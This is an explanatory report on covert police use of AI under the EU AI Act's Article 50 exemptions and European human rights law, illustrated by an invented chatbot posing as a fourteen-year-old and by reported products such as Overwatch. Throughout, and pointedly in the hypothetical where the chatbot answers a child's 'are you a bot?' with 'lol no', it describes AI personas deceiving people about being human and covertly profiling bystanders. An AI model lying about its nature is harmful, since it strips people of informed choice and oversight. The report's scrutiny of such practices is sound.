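# Oversight safeguards for covert government use of AI systems

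## What is covert government use of AI, and which laws bear on it?

Covert government use of AI means that a public authority uses an AI system without telling the people the system talks to, shows content to or assesses. Police forces are the most likely users. They already work with undercover officers, informants and telephone taps, and AI systems can take over part of that work by holding conversations as a made-up person, producing photographs of people who do not exist, or ranking people by how likely they seem to commit crimes.

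In an invented case, a police force suspects that an adult is approaching children through a group chat for players of an online football game. The chat has thirty members, most of them aged twelve to sixteen. The force adds "Maya", a chatbot posing as a fourteen-year-old, with an AI-generated profile picture. For six weeks Maya jokes about homework, answers private messages at any hour and stores everything that anyone writes. A second program reads the stored messages and gives each member a risk score. The suspect writes to Maya, and so do a dozen children who have nothing to do with the investigation. One girl describes her parents' divorce. A sixteen-year-old boy falsely boasts that he can get pills, and his score goes up. None of the thirty knows that Maya is software, that her picture doesn't show a real person, or that a program is scoring them.

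Massive Blue, a New York company, sells American police departments AI personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media, according to 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*. One of the personas is a 14-year-old boy, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*.

### What each kind of use hides

The children know they are in a conversation, but a covert chatbot leads them to believe they are talking to a human being. An officer posing as Maya would also deceive them, about name, age and occupation, but they would be right that they were talking to a person. An officer can keep up only so many friendships at once, while the same software could befriend all thirty members and the members of many other chats.

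An authority uses undisclosed synthetic media when it hides the fact that AI generated or altered an image, audio clip or video. This can happen even when a human does all the talking. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* describes a Connecticut police officer who used age-regression software to pass for a 14-year-old girl. Police there say the technique spares them from using photographs of real children. Police can also combine synthetic media with an invented persona. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) reports one such case, an arrest in which the suspect thought he was going to meet a 15-year-old boy.

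Automated profiling is the automated processing of personal data to assess or predict something about a person, and the authority hides the fact that any assessment is taking place. Nobody deceives the boy who boasted about pills, but he never interacts with the scoring program and has no reason to suspect it exists. That makes profiling the hardest of these uses to discover from outside. A suspicious child can ask Maya whether it is a bot, or run the profile picture through a detection tool, but the boy doesn't know there is a score to look for. If an officer later comes to his home, he has no way to trace the visit back to a joke in a chat.

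### AI law: duties to tell people, and an exemption

Two bodies of law bear on Maya. The newer one deals with AI directly, and its main European text is the AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. It divides them between the provider, who develops an AI system and supplies it or puts it into service, and the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Article 50* page lists four main duties.

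| Kind of system | Who owes the duty | What the duty is | In the group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that interact directly with people | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Maya's messages |
| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Maya's picture and, in principle, its messages |
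| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to the system | Only if the scoring program worked from bodily data such as faces or voices |
| Deep fakes, and AI-written text published to inform the public | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Maya's picture, if it meets the Act's definition of a deep fake |

Oddly, this division means that if the police force buys Maya ready-made, the company that sold it has the duty to let the children know that they are talking to software. If the force builds Maya itself, it is the provider and has that duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a public authority with an in-house chatbot as an example of a provider. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle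 what the Act means, but they are the fullest official reading so far.

The table has no row for the risk score. The Commission says the chatbot duty does not cover back-end decision-support systems, whose users see the output but cannot interact with the system, and a score that only police officers read looks much like one of these. Article 50, the Act's transparency article, does the least about this use, though it is the hardest for people to notice. It leaves other information duties in place, including those in data protection law, so the boy may have rights under other laws.

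The ordinary rule for chatbots, by contrast, is strict. Providers must design a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or the exchange suggests that a person is confused about it. The Commission justifies disclosure by the risks of impersonation, deception and manipulation at scale, and by people's interest in making informed decisions about what they are dealing with. A company's chatbot in that football chat would have to disclose that it is an AI the first time a child asked.

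Maya does not have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-made content. Each of the four duties has a law-enforcement exemption, which, broadly, applies where the law authorises the use of AI to fight crime. The Commission gives an "AI-undercover agent" as an example. The exemption removes only this duty to tell people, so the rules on evidence and human rights law still apply.

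### Human rights law: two texts and two courts

Human rights law binds the police force whether or not it uses AI. The older of the two main European human rights texts is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has more member states. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention. Any person, group or non-governmental organisation that claims to be the victim of a breach by a member state may complain to the court after trying the remedies available in that state.

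Three articles of the Convention matter most here. Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for "private and family life, his home and his correspondence", and allows a public authority to interfere only under certain conditions.

Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. Anyone charged with an offence has a right to know the accusation in detail, to prepare a defence and to examine the witnesses against them. The right to examine witnesses is hard to apply when the evidence comes from software. The European Court of Human Rights does not decide which evidence national courts may admit. *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025), a summary by the Court's Registry (its permanent staff) that does not bind the judges, explains that the Court considers whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, including whether the defendant had a chance to dispute the authenticity of the evidence.

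Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles anyone whose Convention rights the state has violated to an effective remedy before a national authority, even if the officials responsible were doing their jobs.

These articles protect different people. Article 6 helps only those who are eventually charged, which in the group chat means the suspect and perhaps the boy with the imaginary pills. The girl who wrote about her parents' divorce will never go to court, so any protection she has must come from Articles 8 and 13. The same is true of nearly everyone else in the chat.

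The European Union has its own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016), and its Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what the Charter means. Article 7 of the Charter corresponds to Article 8 of the Convention, while Article 8 of the Charter is a separate right to the protection of personal data, which includes access to data collected about you and control by an independent authority. Article 47 of the Charter gives a right to a remedy before a tribunal, whereas Article 13 of the Convention requires only a remedy before a "national authority". Where the two texts protect the same right, it has the same meaning in both, though EU law may give it more protection.

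The Charter has a narrower reach, because it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. A police force that relies on an exemption in the AI Act is arguably implementing EU law. A British force is outside the EU, so of the two texts only the Convention binds it.

### The three-step test under Article 8

Most of the European law on secret state methods has developed from Article 8 of the Convention. In applying it, the Strasbourg court asks in turn whether the state interfered with the right, whether the interference had a proper basis in law, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate purpose.

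The threshold for an interference is low. The Strasbourg court has found one where authorities recorded telephone calls, tracked a car by GPS, obtained only a list of the calls between two people, or stored information about a woman's telephone, e-mail and internet use without her knowledge. In the telephone cases, it also held that whether there is an interference does not depend on what the authorities later do with the stored information. Storing six weeks of children's messages would very probably count. It is harder to say whether the conversation itself interferes with private life, since the children chose to write to Maya.

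In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, a case about the mass interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights repeated that a measure must have a basis in domestic law and that practice alone is not enough. The law must also be accessible to the public and foreseeable in its effects. The court explained in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* that foreseeability has a special meaning when the state acts in secret. People must be able to learn from clear and detailed rules in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may intercept their communications, but they need not be able to predict when this will happen, since they could then change their behaviour.

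*Glukhin v. Russia*, a 2023 judgment on facial recognition, is probably the closest the European Court of Human Rights has come to AI on this point. Russian law allowed the processing of biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice". The judges strongly doubted that this was precise enough, because the phrase seemed to cover any type of court proceedings. The *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), by the Court's Registry, notes that they wanted detailed rules on scope and strong safeguards against abuse. A police statute that permitted "suitable technical means" without further detail would be a poor legal basis for Maya. The Court can find a violation on this ground alone.

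The last requirement is necessity. The state must name a legitimate aim from the list in Article 8, which is seldom difficult when the aim is to prevent crime. It must then show that the measure was necessary, and the Court has insisted since 1981 that "necessary" means more than useful, reasonable or desirable. The measure must meet a pressing social need, and the interference must be proportionate to the aim. National authorities make the first assessment with some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, but the Court reviews the result. Protecting children from a predator is among the most pressing needs. Proportionality would be the weak point in Maya's case, because the force had one suspect but collected the private messages of a dozen children and scored all thirty members without particular reason to suspect twenty-nine of them.

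When someone challenges a surveillance law as a whole, the Court usually considers lawfulness and necessity together. It examines whether the law contains enough safeguards to limit the power to what is necessary, and over the years it has developed a list of these safeguards.

### Why secrecy is the difficulty

The three-step test works only if somebody asks a court or another independent body to apply it. Disclosure normally ensures that someone does, because people who know what an authority is doing can object. It also lets people protect themselves, so a child who knew that Maya was a police chatbot would not tell it about her family. When an authority hides its use of AI, people can't choose to withhold information or complain.

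Secrecy also prevents authorities from meeting an ordinary requirement of Article 8. The Strasbourg court expects them to decide fairly before they interfere with private life, which normally means involving the person concerned. Police cannot consult a suspect about a plan to deceive him. In *Roman Zakharov*, the court faced the same problem with telephone interception. It reasoned that any review before or during surveillance has to happen without the person's knowledge, so the person can neither take part nor seek a remedy. The procedures themselves must therefore supply "adequate and equivalent guarantees", preferably under a judge's control, so that someone independent examines the measure on the person's behalf.

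The AI Act leaves much of that work undone. It makes the exemption for chatbots subject to "appropriate safeguards" for third parties but does not define the term, and Article 50 does not require even these safeguards for deep fakes. The two bodies of law therefore leave open what should replace disclosure when the law lets the state hide its use of AI.

The surveillance cases are the obvious place to look, since no other branch of European human rights law has dealt for so long with people who do not know what the state is doing to them. But judges developed those rules mainly for telephone taps, where the state listens to a person talking to a friend, whereas in the football chat the state itself poses as the friend.

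## What do the law-enforcement exemptions from AI transparency allow?

The more the AI Act lets the police hide, the more the surveillance rules have to make up for. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, has an exemption for fighting crime in each of its four numbered duties. The exemptions look alike, but their wording differs in ways that matter to the children in Maya's football chat.

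| Duty that the exemption lifts | Who owes it | What the law must do | Purposes covered | Safeguards for the rights of third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): let people know that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Authorise the system | Detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | Required. Chatbots that the public can use to report a crime are never exempt |
| Article 50(2): mark synthetic content so that software can detect it | Provider | Authorise it (the text does not specify whether "it" is the system or the use) | Detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | Not mentioned |
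| Article 50(3): tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in operation | Deployer | Permit the system | Detect, prevent or investigate crime | Required, and the use must comply with EU law |
| Article 50(4): disclose deep fakes | Deployer | Authorise the use | Detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | Not mentioned |
| Article 50(4): disclose AI-written text that informs the public | Deployer | Authorise the use | Detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | Not mentioned |

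### Chatbots

A chatbot must disclose that it is software by the first exchange at the latest. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (*Annex to the Communication to the Commission*, 2026) set a higher standard for chatbots that may talk to children. The notice must be in terms a child can follow, and the chatbot should repeat it from time to time because one notice at the start will probably not be enough. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, must also disclose whom it is acting for. If a toy company used an AI agent called Maya to talk to children, Maya would have to tell them that it is software, remind them now and then, and name the company.

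The law-enforcement exemption removes all of this and does not keep even a duty to stop pretending when a child asks directly. If a twelve-year-old types "are you a bot?", Article 50 does not stop Maya from replying "lol no". Whether the police may let it lie to a child then depends on national criminal procedure and human rights law.

The exemption never covers chatbots that people use to report crime. The Commission describes these as public systems for reporting an offence, and its examples include chatbots on police websites, police telephone hotlines and virtual assistants that take witness statements. The rule makes sense because people who use these systems have contacted the police voluntarily, and the police gain nothing by deceiving them.

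The rules are less clear when people report crimes without knowing it. Suppose a police force places a covert chatbot in a forum for victims of investment fraud, where it poses as a fellow victim and asks the others what happened to them. They would be describing offences to a police system, but one with no recognisable reporting function. Under the Commission's wording, the chatbot probably stays exempt, even though the people it deceives are victims.

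Under Article 50(1), a company that sells a chatbot to a police force can be in breach because of how the force uses it. Suppose Massive Blue, the New York company, sold one of its AI personas to a force in Lyon. The company would be a provider under the Act, because the Commission applies the provider duties to companies outside the EU that put their systems on the EU market. Its exemption would depend on the law that governs the force. If the force used the persona to chat with local campaigners whom nobody suspected of a crime, the exemption would no longer apply, since the Commission judges systems with more than one use by the particular deployment. The company would then be in breach because of the missing notice. The force would not be, because Article 50(1) binds only providers, though many other laws would still apply to it. The force would become a provider itself if it modified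 the product, for instance with new training data, and put it into service under its own name.

### Marks, emotion recognition and deep fakes

Providers must mark what their systems generate and, according to the Commission, make a means of detection available to people who may see the content. If the police made Maya's portrait with an ordinary commercial image generator, the suspect could run it through the provider's detection tool and find out that it was synthetic. The exemption lets a provider supply the police with a generator that leaves no mark. Article 50(2) does not require anyone to keep the unmarked pictures in police hands or to help people who come across them later.

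If the children in the football chat sent voice messages and the force used software to infer from their voices who was frightened, that would be emotion recognition. If the software sorted them into groups, such as age bands, that would be biometric categorisation. In either case, the force itself would have to tell the children it was using the software, unless the exemption applied.

This exemption's list of purposes leaves out prosecution. According to the Commission, the duty applies to both live analysis and later analysis of recordings. So if prosecutors used software to gauge a defendant's emotions from a recorded interview in order to prosecute him, the wording would not let them keep that from him. The legislature may not have intended this, but the three other paragraphs do include the word "prosecute".

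The definition of a deep fake covers content that resembles "existing persons", and Maya does not exist. The Commission reads the phrase broadly, so that it is enough if the person could plausibly exist, and it expressly counts realistic AI-generated personas. On that reading, Maya's portrait is a deep fake, and the force would have to label it if it were not exempt. This reading favours the public but stretches the word "existing" a good deal. If the EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view, faces that resemble nobody in particular would not need labels, and the police would not need an exemption for them.

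The Commission's example of a deep fake that the law might authorise is an AI-generated video of events that never happened. Its example for published text is an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review. The warning has little to do with undercover work, since readers know it comes from the police, and it is hard to see how hiding that software wrote it would help prevent an attack.

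The duty on published text does not apply to the football chat, because the Commission does not treat messages in a small closed group as published. It could apply to a persona that poses as a student protester and posts publicly about politics. Those posts would need a label unless the law authorised this use of AI to fight crime, or a human reviewed them and someone took editorial responsibility.

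### Safeguards for third parties

Article 50 requires safeguards for Maya's messages but not for its fake face. The Commission narrows this gap, though almost in passing. In its discussion of chatbots, it explains that the authorising law must clearly set out the purposes and circumstances of the use and provide for safeguards. It then says that the same explanations are relevant to marking, deep fakes and published text. Read literally, this makes every exemption depend on a law that contains safeguards.

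A cross-reference in non-binding guidelines is weak support for such a large requirement. The legislature mentioned safeguards in two paragraphs of Article 50 but not in the others, and a government that wanted to use unlabelled deep fakes would argue that the omission was deliberate. A defence lawyer would reply that an exemption from a fundamental-rights protection should not be wider for deep fakes than for fake conversations. Both arguments are reasonable, but the practical difference may be small where the European Convention on Human Rights applies, because the Convention requires safeguards however Article 50 is worded.

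A bigger problem is that the Commission does not explain what would count as an appropriate safeguard in police work. It does explain the phrase for film-makers and satirists, because the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) use the same words about artistic deep fakes. There it mentions protecting personal data and intellectual property, and says that people who make such works must respect those rights when creating and publishing the content.

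In the football chat, that would at least oblige the force to protect what the girl wrote about her parents' divorce. It would not set how long the force may keep her messages or who may read them. Nor would it protect the suspect, who is the target and not a third party in the ordinary sense of the words. The boy who boasted about pills entered the chat as a bystander, but he may lose whatever protection bystanders have once a program raises his score. Article 50 has no rule for people who move from one group to the other.

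The Commission also extends the exemption beyond police forces to other national and EU authorities, provided that the law authorises them to use the system against criminal offences and includes safeguards. A tax authority that investigates criminal fraud could therefore run a covert chatbot. A benefits office checking whether a claimant has moved in with a partner could not, unless it was investigating a crime. In many countries the same staff do both routine checks and criminal investigations, and a single conversation may shift from one to the other.

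The Commission leaves the rules on documenting, disclosing, admitting and assessing evidence unchanged under all four paragraphs. It also notes that the Act can prohibit an AI system that complies with Article 50.

### Does the authorising law have to mention AI?

The Commission's guidelines point in different directions on how specifically a law must authorise covert use of AI. In the passage on chatbots, the Commission reasons that the AI Act is technology-neutral, so a national law need not identify or authorise specific AI systems, as long as their use is "generally envisaged" within the activity that the law authorises. In the passage on emotion recognition, however, it says the other exemptions require "an explicit law authorising the non-transparent use" of AI systems, whereas for emotion recognition the general rules on police powers are enough if they let the police use it without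 telling people.

A hypothetical statute shows how the two passages differ. It lets officers investigating serious offences communicate online under a false identity if a judge approves. The legislature passed it in 2012 with human officers in mind. A government lawyer could defend Maya under the chatbot passage by arguing that the statute authorises talking to suspects under a false identity and that Maya is a modern way of doing so. That argument fails under the emotion-recognition passage because the statute does not explicitly mention AI or hiding its use.

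If the legislature adds a clause that lets officers use automated systems for these conversations without revealing that they are automated, the statute passes both tests without naming a product. Probably the best way to reconcile the two passages is to require a law that explicitly allows the authority to hide its use of AI but leaves the choice of system open, so that parliament need not legislate again each time the police change supplier.

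Article 50(1) exempts AI systems that the law authorises, but the 2012 statute authorises people. An officer with a false name deceives a child about who is writing, while Maya also deceives her into believing that a person is writing. It would be odd to find permission for that further deception in a law whose drafters had only thought of false identities. There is a case for the looser view, since statutes cannot keep up with technology and the sentence in the emotion-recognition passage may be only an aside explaining why the Act says "permitted" there and "authorised" elsewhere. But even as an aside, it fits the text of Article 50(1).

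The Commission interprets the exception for obviously artificial chatbots restrictively because the exception takes protection away from people. It does not repeat this reasoning in its passage on law enforcement, but the reasoning applies more strongly there, since someone dealing with an obvious robot at least knows what it is. The Strasbourg court's doubts in *Glukhin* about a vague Russian law on biometric data also support a narrow reading of the law-enforcement exemptions.

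Even if the looser view were right, the 2012 statute would have another weakness. It covers purposes (serious offences) and circumstances (a judge's approval) but has no safeguards for third parties. A government could argue that its general law on data protection in police work provides them, but the Commission requires the law authorising the AI system to provide for the safeguards, and does not discuss whether a separate law would be enough. Until a court decides, a police force that relies on a statute like this one is taking a risk.

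### When an officer sends the messages

Suppose Maya's software only suggests replies, and a detective reads each one, changes a word or two and sends it. This looks the same to the children as before, but the legal position is quite different because Article 50(1) covers only systems that interact directly with people. The Commission excludes exchanges in which a person uses AI as a tool, such as when customer service staff use software to help them write to customers. A service that mixes human and AI messages must disclose the AI-generated ones unless people have properly reviewed and sent them as the main participants in the conversation.

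Article 50(1) therefore places no duty on the detective's messages, so they need no exemption. It also doesn't require a law authorising the tool, or any safeguards for third parties. This is defensible, because the children believe they are talking to a human being, and in a sense they are. But the software removes the limit on how many children one detective can befriend, which was one of the few natural restraints on undercover work online.

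The Commission tries to prevent abuse by keeping a system within the transparency duty even if a person could step in or review its messages. Its list of exempt systems includes ones that investigators use "under human control" to communicate with possible offenders, and these would not need an exemption if general human control took them outside the duty. The test is whether somebody properly reviewed and sent the particular message.

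Whether Article 50(1) applies depends on whether the detective reviews the messages properly. A detective who approves 400 messages an hour has nine seconds for each, including the time to read what the child wrote. The passage on chatbots gives no test for proper review. For published text, the Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and rejects superficial checks. That definition was written for a different duty, but it is a natural standard to use here, and a nine-second review would not meet it. Only the police force knows how long its detective spent, so without a log of drafts, edits and sending times, nobody could establish later whether Article 50(1) applied.

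The other duties apply even when a person sends the messages. The provider of the drafting tool still has to mark the text it generates, unless an exemption applies, and the Commission still considers an AI-generated portrait a deep fake. A police force that keeps a person in every conversation can therefore avoid Article 50(1) and still need authorisation to use such a portrait covertly.

### The guidelines' status and the dates

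The guidelines took about six months to reach their final form. The European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026), published on 8 May, invited comments on a draft until 3 June. The law firm Mishcon de Reya compared that draft with the July text in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) and found important clarifications on territorial reach, how several duties can apply to a single system, who the duties apply to, and AI agents. The wording on agents matters for covert policing because a persona like Maya, which starts conversations and keeps them going for weeks, is closer to an agent than to a chatbot that waits for questions.

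The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, shortly before the duties were due to apply. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would be formally adopted once all the language versions were available and would apply only from then. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice by the European documentation centre at the University of Valencia, gives their EU Official Journal reference as C/2026/6005, dated 12 November 2026.

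Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation the EU adopted in 2026, postponed only the marking duty. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with that duty. Chatbots had no such delay, even those that also generate pictures.

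The Commission does not require anyone to label deep fakes that date from before 2 August 2026. On this reading, a police force that generated a few hundred portraits of imaginary teenagers before then can keep using them without labelling them or relying on the exemption. An authority that now publishes older AI-written text, however, must label it unless an exemption applies.

### Outside the Act: national security and the Council of Europe's AI convention

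The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body is involved (Article 2(3)). If an intelligence service used Maya solely to protect national security, for example to get close to a recruiter for a terrorist group, it would need no exemption from Article 50, and third parties in the recruiter's chat group would have no safeguards under the Act.

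A police force that pursued the same recruiter for a criminal offence would be under the Act. Terrorism is usually both a crime and a threat to national security, so whether the Act applies often depends on whether a system is used "exclusively" for national security. According to the recitals, a system comes within the Act's scope if it is also used for law enforcement, even temporarily. It is less clear what happens if the intelligence service runs the chatbot alone and then gives the transcripts to the police. This arrangement would appeal to an authority that wanted to avoid the conditions on the law-enforcement exemption.

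The European Convention on Human Rights has no comparable gap. Article 8 lists national security among the aims that can justify interfering with private life, so a state acting for that reason must still meet the article's other requirements.

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which it opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty is separate from the 1950 Convention, and the Strasbourg court does not enforce it. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. Unlike the AI Act, it is open to countries outside Europe. The United States was among the first to sign, on the same day as the United Kingdom and the EU.

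The treaty's notice rule is weaker than Article 50's. Parties must seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people interacting with an AI system are told it is not human. The treaty has no separate police exemption and hardly needs one, because a government can argue that notice is never appropriate in an undercover operation. Parties may also exclude activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they still respect international human rights law and their democratic institutions.

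The treaty is stronger on remedies. Parties must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems, and must let the people concerned complain to a competent authority. Article 50 also depends on complaints, and the Commission notes that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the national market surveillance authority. Neither kind of complaint is much use to a child who thinks Maya is a girl from another school. The treaty also requires parties to make sure that there are records of AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that these reach the bodies authorized to see them. This might help her, because an inspector with such a record could find out about Maya without waiting for one of the children to become suspicious.

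## How have police used covert chatbots so far?

Almost all the public evidence on covert police chatbots concerns one American product, Massive Blue's Overwatch, and much of it comes from the company's sales material. Investigators have also used computer-generated children to find offenders, but in the best-known cases a person typed the messages. In the EU, whether Article 50(1) applied would depend on whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

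### Sweetie, the forerunner

In 2013 the Dutch branch of the children's charity Terre des Hommes created Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old girl from the Philippines, to find adults who pay children to perform sexual acts on webcam. Four researchers in Amsterdam posed as Sweetie in public chat rooms for ten weeks, typing the messages themselves. Terre des Hommes reported that about 20,000 people approached her and that the researchers identified 1,000 of them, in 71 countries, from details they gave away and from open sources such as social media. The charity passed the names to Interpol, and an Australian court convicted the first of these people in 2014.

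These are the charity's own figures, but they show why an investigator would want to automate the work. Twenty thousand approaches in ten weeks is 500 a week for each researcher, far more than one person can follow up. Terre des Hommes later developed Sweetie 2.0, which was meant to use software to hold the conversations.

Dutch law also had to change, because the grooming offence originally required a real child. Since 2019 it has also covered adults who approach a virtual creation presented as a child under sixteen.

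### How Overwatch works

Overwatch combines several existing technologies, according to Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025), which introduces a podcast interview with two 404 Media reporters. Software scans open social media and other internet channels for signs of crime and picks out potential suspects, and a persona then contacts them. Each persona has its own social media accounts and an AI-generated profile picture, and can continue the conversation by text message or in apps such as Signal.

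Massive Blue gives its personas detailed biographies. "Jason", the 14-year-old, is a shy, bilingual only child whose parents came from Ecuador. He likes anime and hiking, and finds it hard to talk to girls. "Heidi" is a lonely, divorced 36-year-old activist from San Francisco. A "honeypot" persona is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen. Other personas include escorts, pimps, money launderers and people who extort money with sexual images.

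Criminal Legal News reports that the woman from Dearborn speaks the appropriate dialect of Arabic, but this appears to be the company's description of its product. Without a transcript, readers can't tell whether her Arabic would convince a native speaker or whether Jason could keep his story consistent for a month, and no transcript of a real operation appears to be public.

It is also unclear whether an officer reads the messages before they go out. The company advertises "lifelike virtual agents" that "infiltrate and engage criminal networks", which suggests that the software converses by itself.

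### The Pinal County contract

Massive Blue's best-documented customer is Pinal County, Arizona, which signed a $360,000 contract. Departments get up to 50 personas, according to *New AI policing program could entrap innocent Americans*, an opinion column in The Blaze. Criminal Legal News puts the county's spending higher, at nearly half a million dollars. The sheriff reported no arrests after six months of use, although the department was following a lead in an arson case.

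404 Media reported in April 2025 that Overwatch had led to no known arrests as of summer 2024. Later accounts tend to omit that date. For example, Malwarebytes wrote a month later that the software had reportedly played no part in any arrest "so far", though the evidence only covered the period up to summer 2024.

The lack of arrests doesn't prove that the personas are useless. Trafficking cases take a long time, and police may use a chatbot to find a lead, make the arrest by other means and never mention the chatbot. Still, ordinary stings produce visible results much sooner. In Connecticut, police credit one undercover operation with more than two dozen arrests in 2026, according to CBS News' *Stamford, Conn., police say undercover sting operation against internet predators*. The comparison is rough because a man who turns up to meet a child is easier to arrest than a trafficking network.

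Emanuel Maiberg, one of the 404 Media reporters, told Malwarebytes that departments buy the product anyway because human trafficking is so poorly understood that buyers will entertain "a high tech science fiction solution". He said nobody would believe a chatbot could reduce gun crime. This is his interpretation, but it is consistent with departments having bought the product before it had results.

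### Protesters as targets

According to documents that 404 Media obtained, the personas could gather intelligence on "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists as well as suspected drug and human traffickers. The sales material also offers a college protester as a persona, so the software could pose as a protester to befriend real ones, most of whom are not suspected of a crime.

A conversation with a fake protester could harm someone even if the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects their protest. When 404 Media published its report, the Trump administration had revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. A foreign student who had broken no law could still have had good reason to fear what a new online friend might pass on. There appears to be no public record of a police department using a persona this way,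 so the evidence shows only what the company offered.

In August 2026, the radio programme Here & Now interviewed Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, for a week of reports on police use of AI. WBUR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) describes a company that offers personas to departments "across the country", while the April 2025 report described buyers near the Mexican border. The difference may reflect new sales or only wider marketing.

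A free-speech challenge to covert police chatbots would face an obstacle in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). In that case, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's monitoring of civilian political activity because the plaintiffs had shown only that the monitoring discouraged them from speaking, not that it had caused them a more specific harm. A student who suspects that a member of a campaign's group chat is a chatbot would have even less evidence of harm.

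### Stings in which a person does the talking

News reports can make a sting sound more automated than it was. For example, Cole's article about an October 2026 arrest in Livonia, Michigan, refers to an "AI persona", but court records identify the person the suspect had been messaging since 23 September as an undercover officer, according to CBS News' *Chicago-area man arrested after attempting to meet up with 15-year-old*. The Connecticut officers who use age-regression software to look younger also play the part themselves.

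| Operation | Who ran it | Who held the conversation | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetie, 2013 | Terre des Hommes | Four researchers | 1,000 people identified; first conviction in 2014 |
| Sweetie 2.0 | Terre des Hommes | Software, by design | Unclear |
| Overwatch | American police departments | Software, according to the sales material | No known arrests by summer 2024 |
| Age-regression stings, Connecticut, reported in 2026 | Police | Officers with AI-altered faces | Unclear |
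| Livonia, 2026 | Police | An officer using AI-generated photographs | One arrest, on a federal charge |

The table includes no European police force. None appears to have acknowledged using a covert chatbot, and the European Commission gives an "AI-undercover agent" as an example without naming a user. European police may not have tried the technology, or they may have used it without anyone obtaining records of it.

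### Why so little is known

The public knows about Overwatch because 404 Media filed dozens of records requests. Koebler asked agencies for almost the same seven items, including contracts, use policies, rules on keeping data, audits and reports of cases in which police had used the software. He published the correspondence on MuckRock, a website for public records requests.

Three agencies had records to release. Koebler's *Massive Blue (Pinal County)* shows that the county released redacted emails in August and September 2024 and declared the request fulfilled. Koebler appealed because attachments were missing and the emails discussed not providing the company's initial presentations. The county asked him to identify the relevant passages, received no answer and closed the file.

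The Texas state police released some redacted records but asked the state's attorney general whether they could withhold others, according to Koebler's *Massive Blue (Texas Department of Public Safety)* (2024). They released more after the ruling. The documents 404 Media obtained include a presentation that Massive Blue gave to the department. An Arizona sheriff's office offered 83 pages, some possibly duplicates, for $41.50, according to Koebler's *Massive Blue (Cochise County Sheriff's Office)*.

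Other agencies reported no relevant documents. Koebler's *Massive Blue (Maricopa County Sheriff)* (2024) shows that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, gave this answer only after repeated reminders. Three Texas agencies gave the same answer in Koebler's *Massive Blue (Dallas County Sheriff's Department)*, *Massive Blue (Ellis County Sheriff's Department)* and *Massive Blue (Arlington Police Department)*.

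A records search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an agency does not use the software. US Customs and Border Protection also found no records, but Koebler's *Massive Blue (United States Customs and Border Protection)* (2024) includes the agency's standard notice that Congress has excluded some law-enforcement and national security records from the disclosure law. According to the notice, its inclusion does not indicate whether such records exist. A request that names one company will also miss similar software that a department bought elsewhere or built itself.

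Elected officials learned little more than reporters did. Kevin Cavanaugh, then a member of Pinal County's Board of Supervisors, which controls the county's spending, asked the chief deputy to explain the programme. The chief deputy said he could not go into detail because "it's essentially trade secrets" and he did not want to help criminals. Massive Blue's founder likewise told reporters that disclosing proprietary information could jeopardise investigations and endanger victims.

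This argument has some merit, because a persona is useless once its targets know its name and life story. But it doesn't explain why the company would not disclose how many arrests its product had helped to make. A county could also publish the number of people its personas had contacted, or its rules on deleting their messages, without exposing a single persona. The arrest and contact figures would also show whether the money was well spent.

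### What automation changes

Undercover conversations take up officers' time, so police usually have to choose a suspect before they start one. Chatbots need so little of that time that police can talk to many people first and decide afterwards who is a suspect. Fifty personas with twenty conversations each would reach a thousand people at once. Many of them would be bystanders, like most of the children in Maya's football chat.

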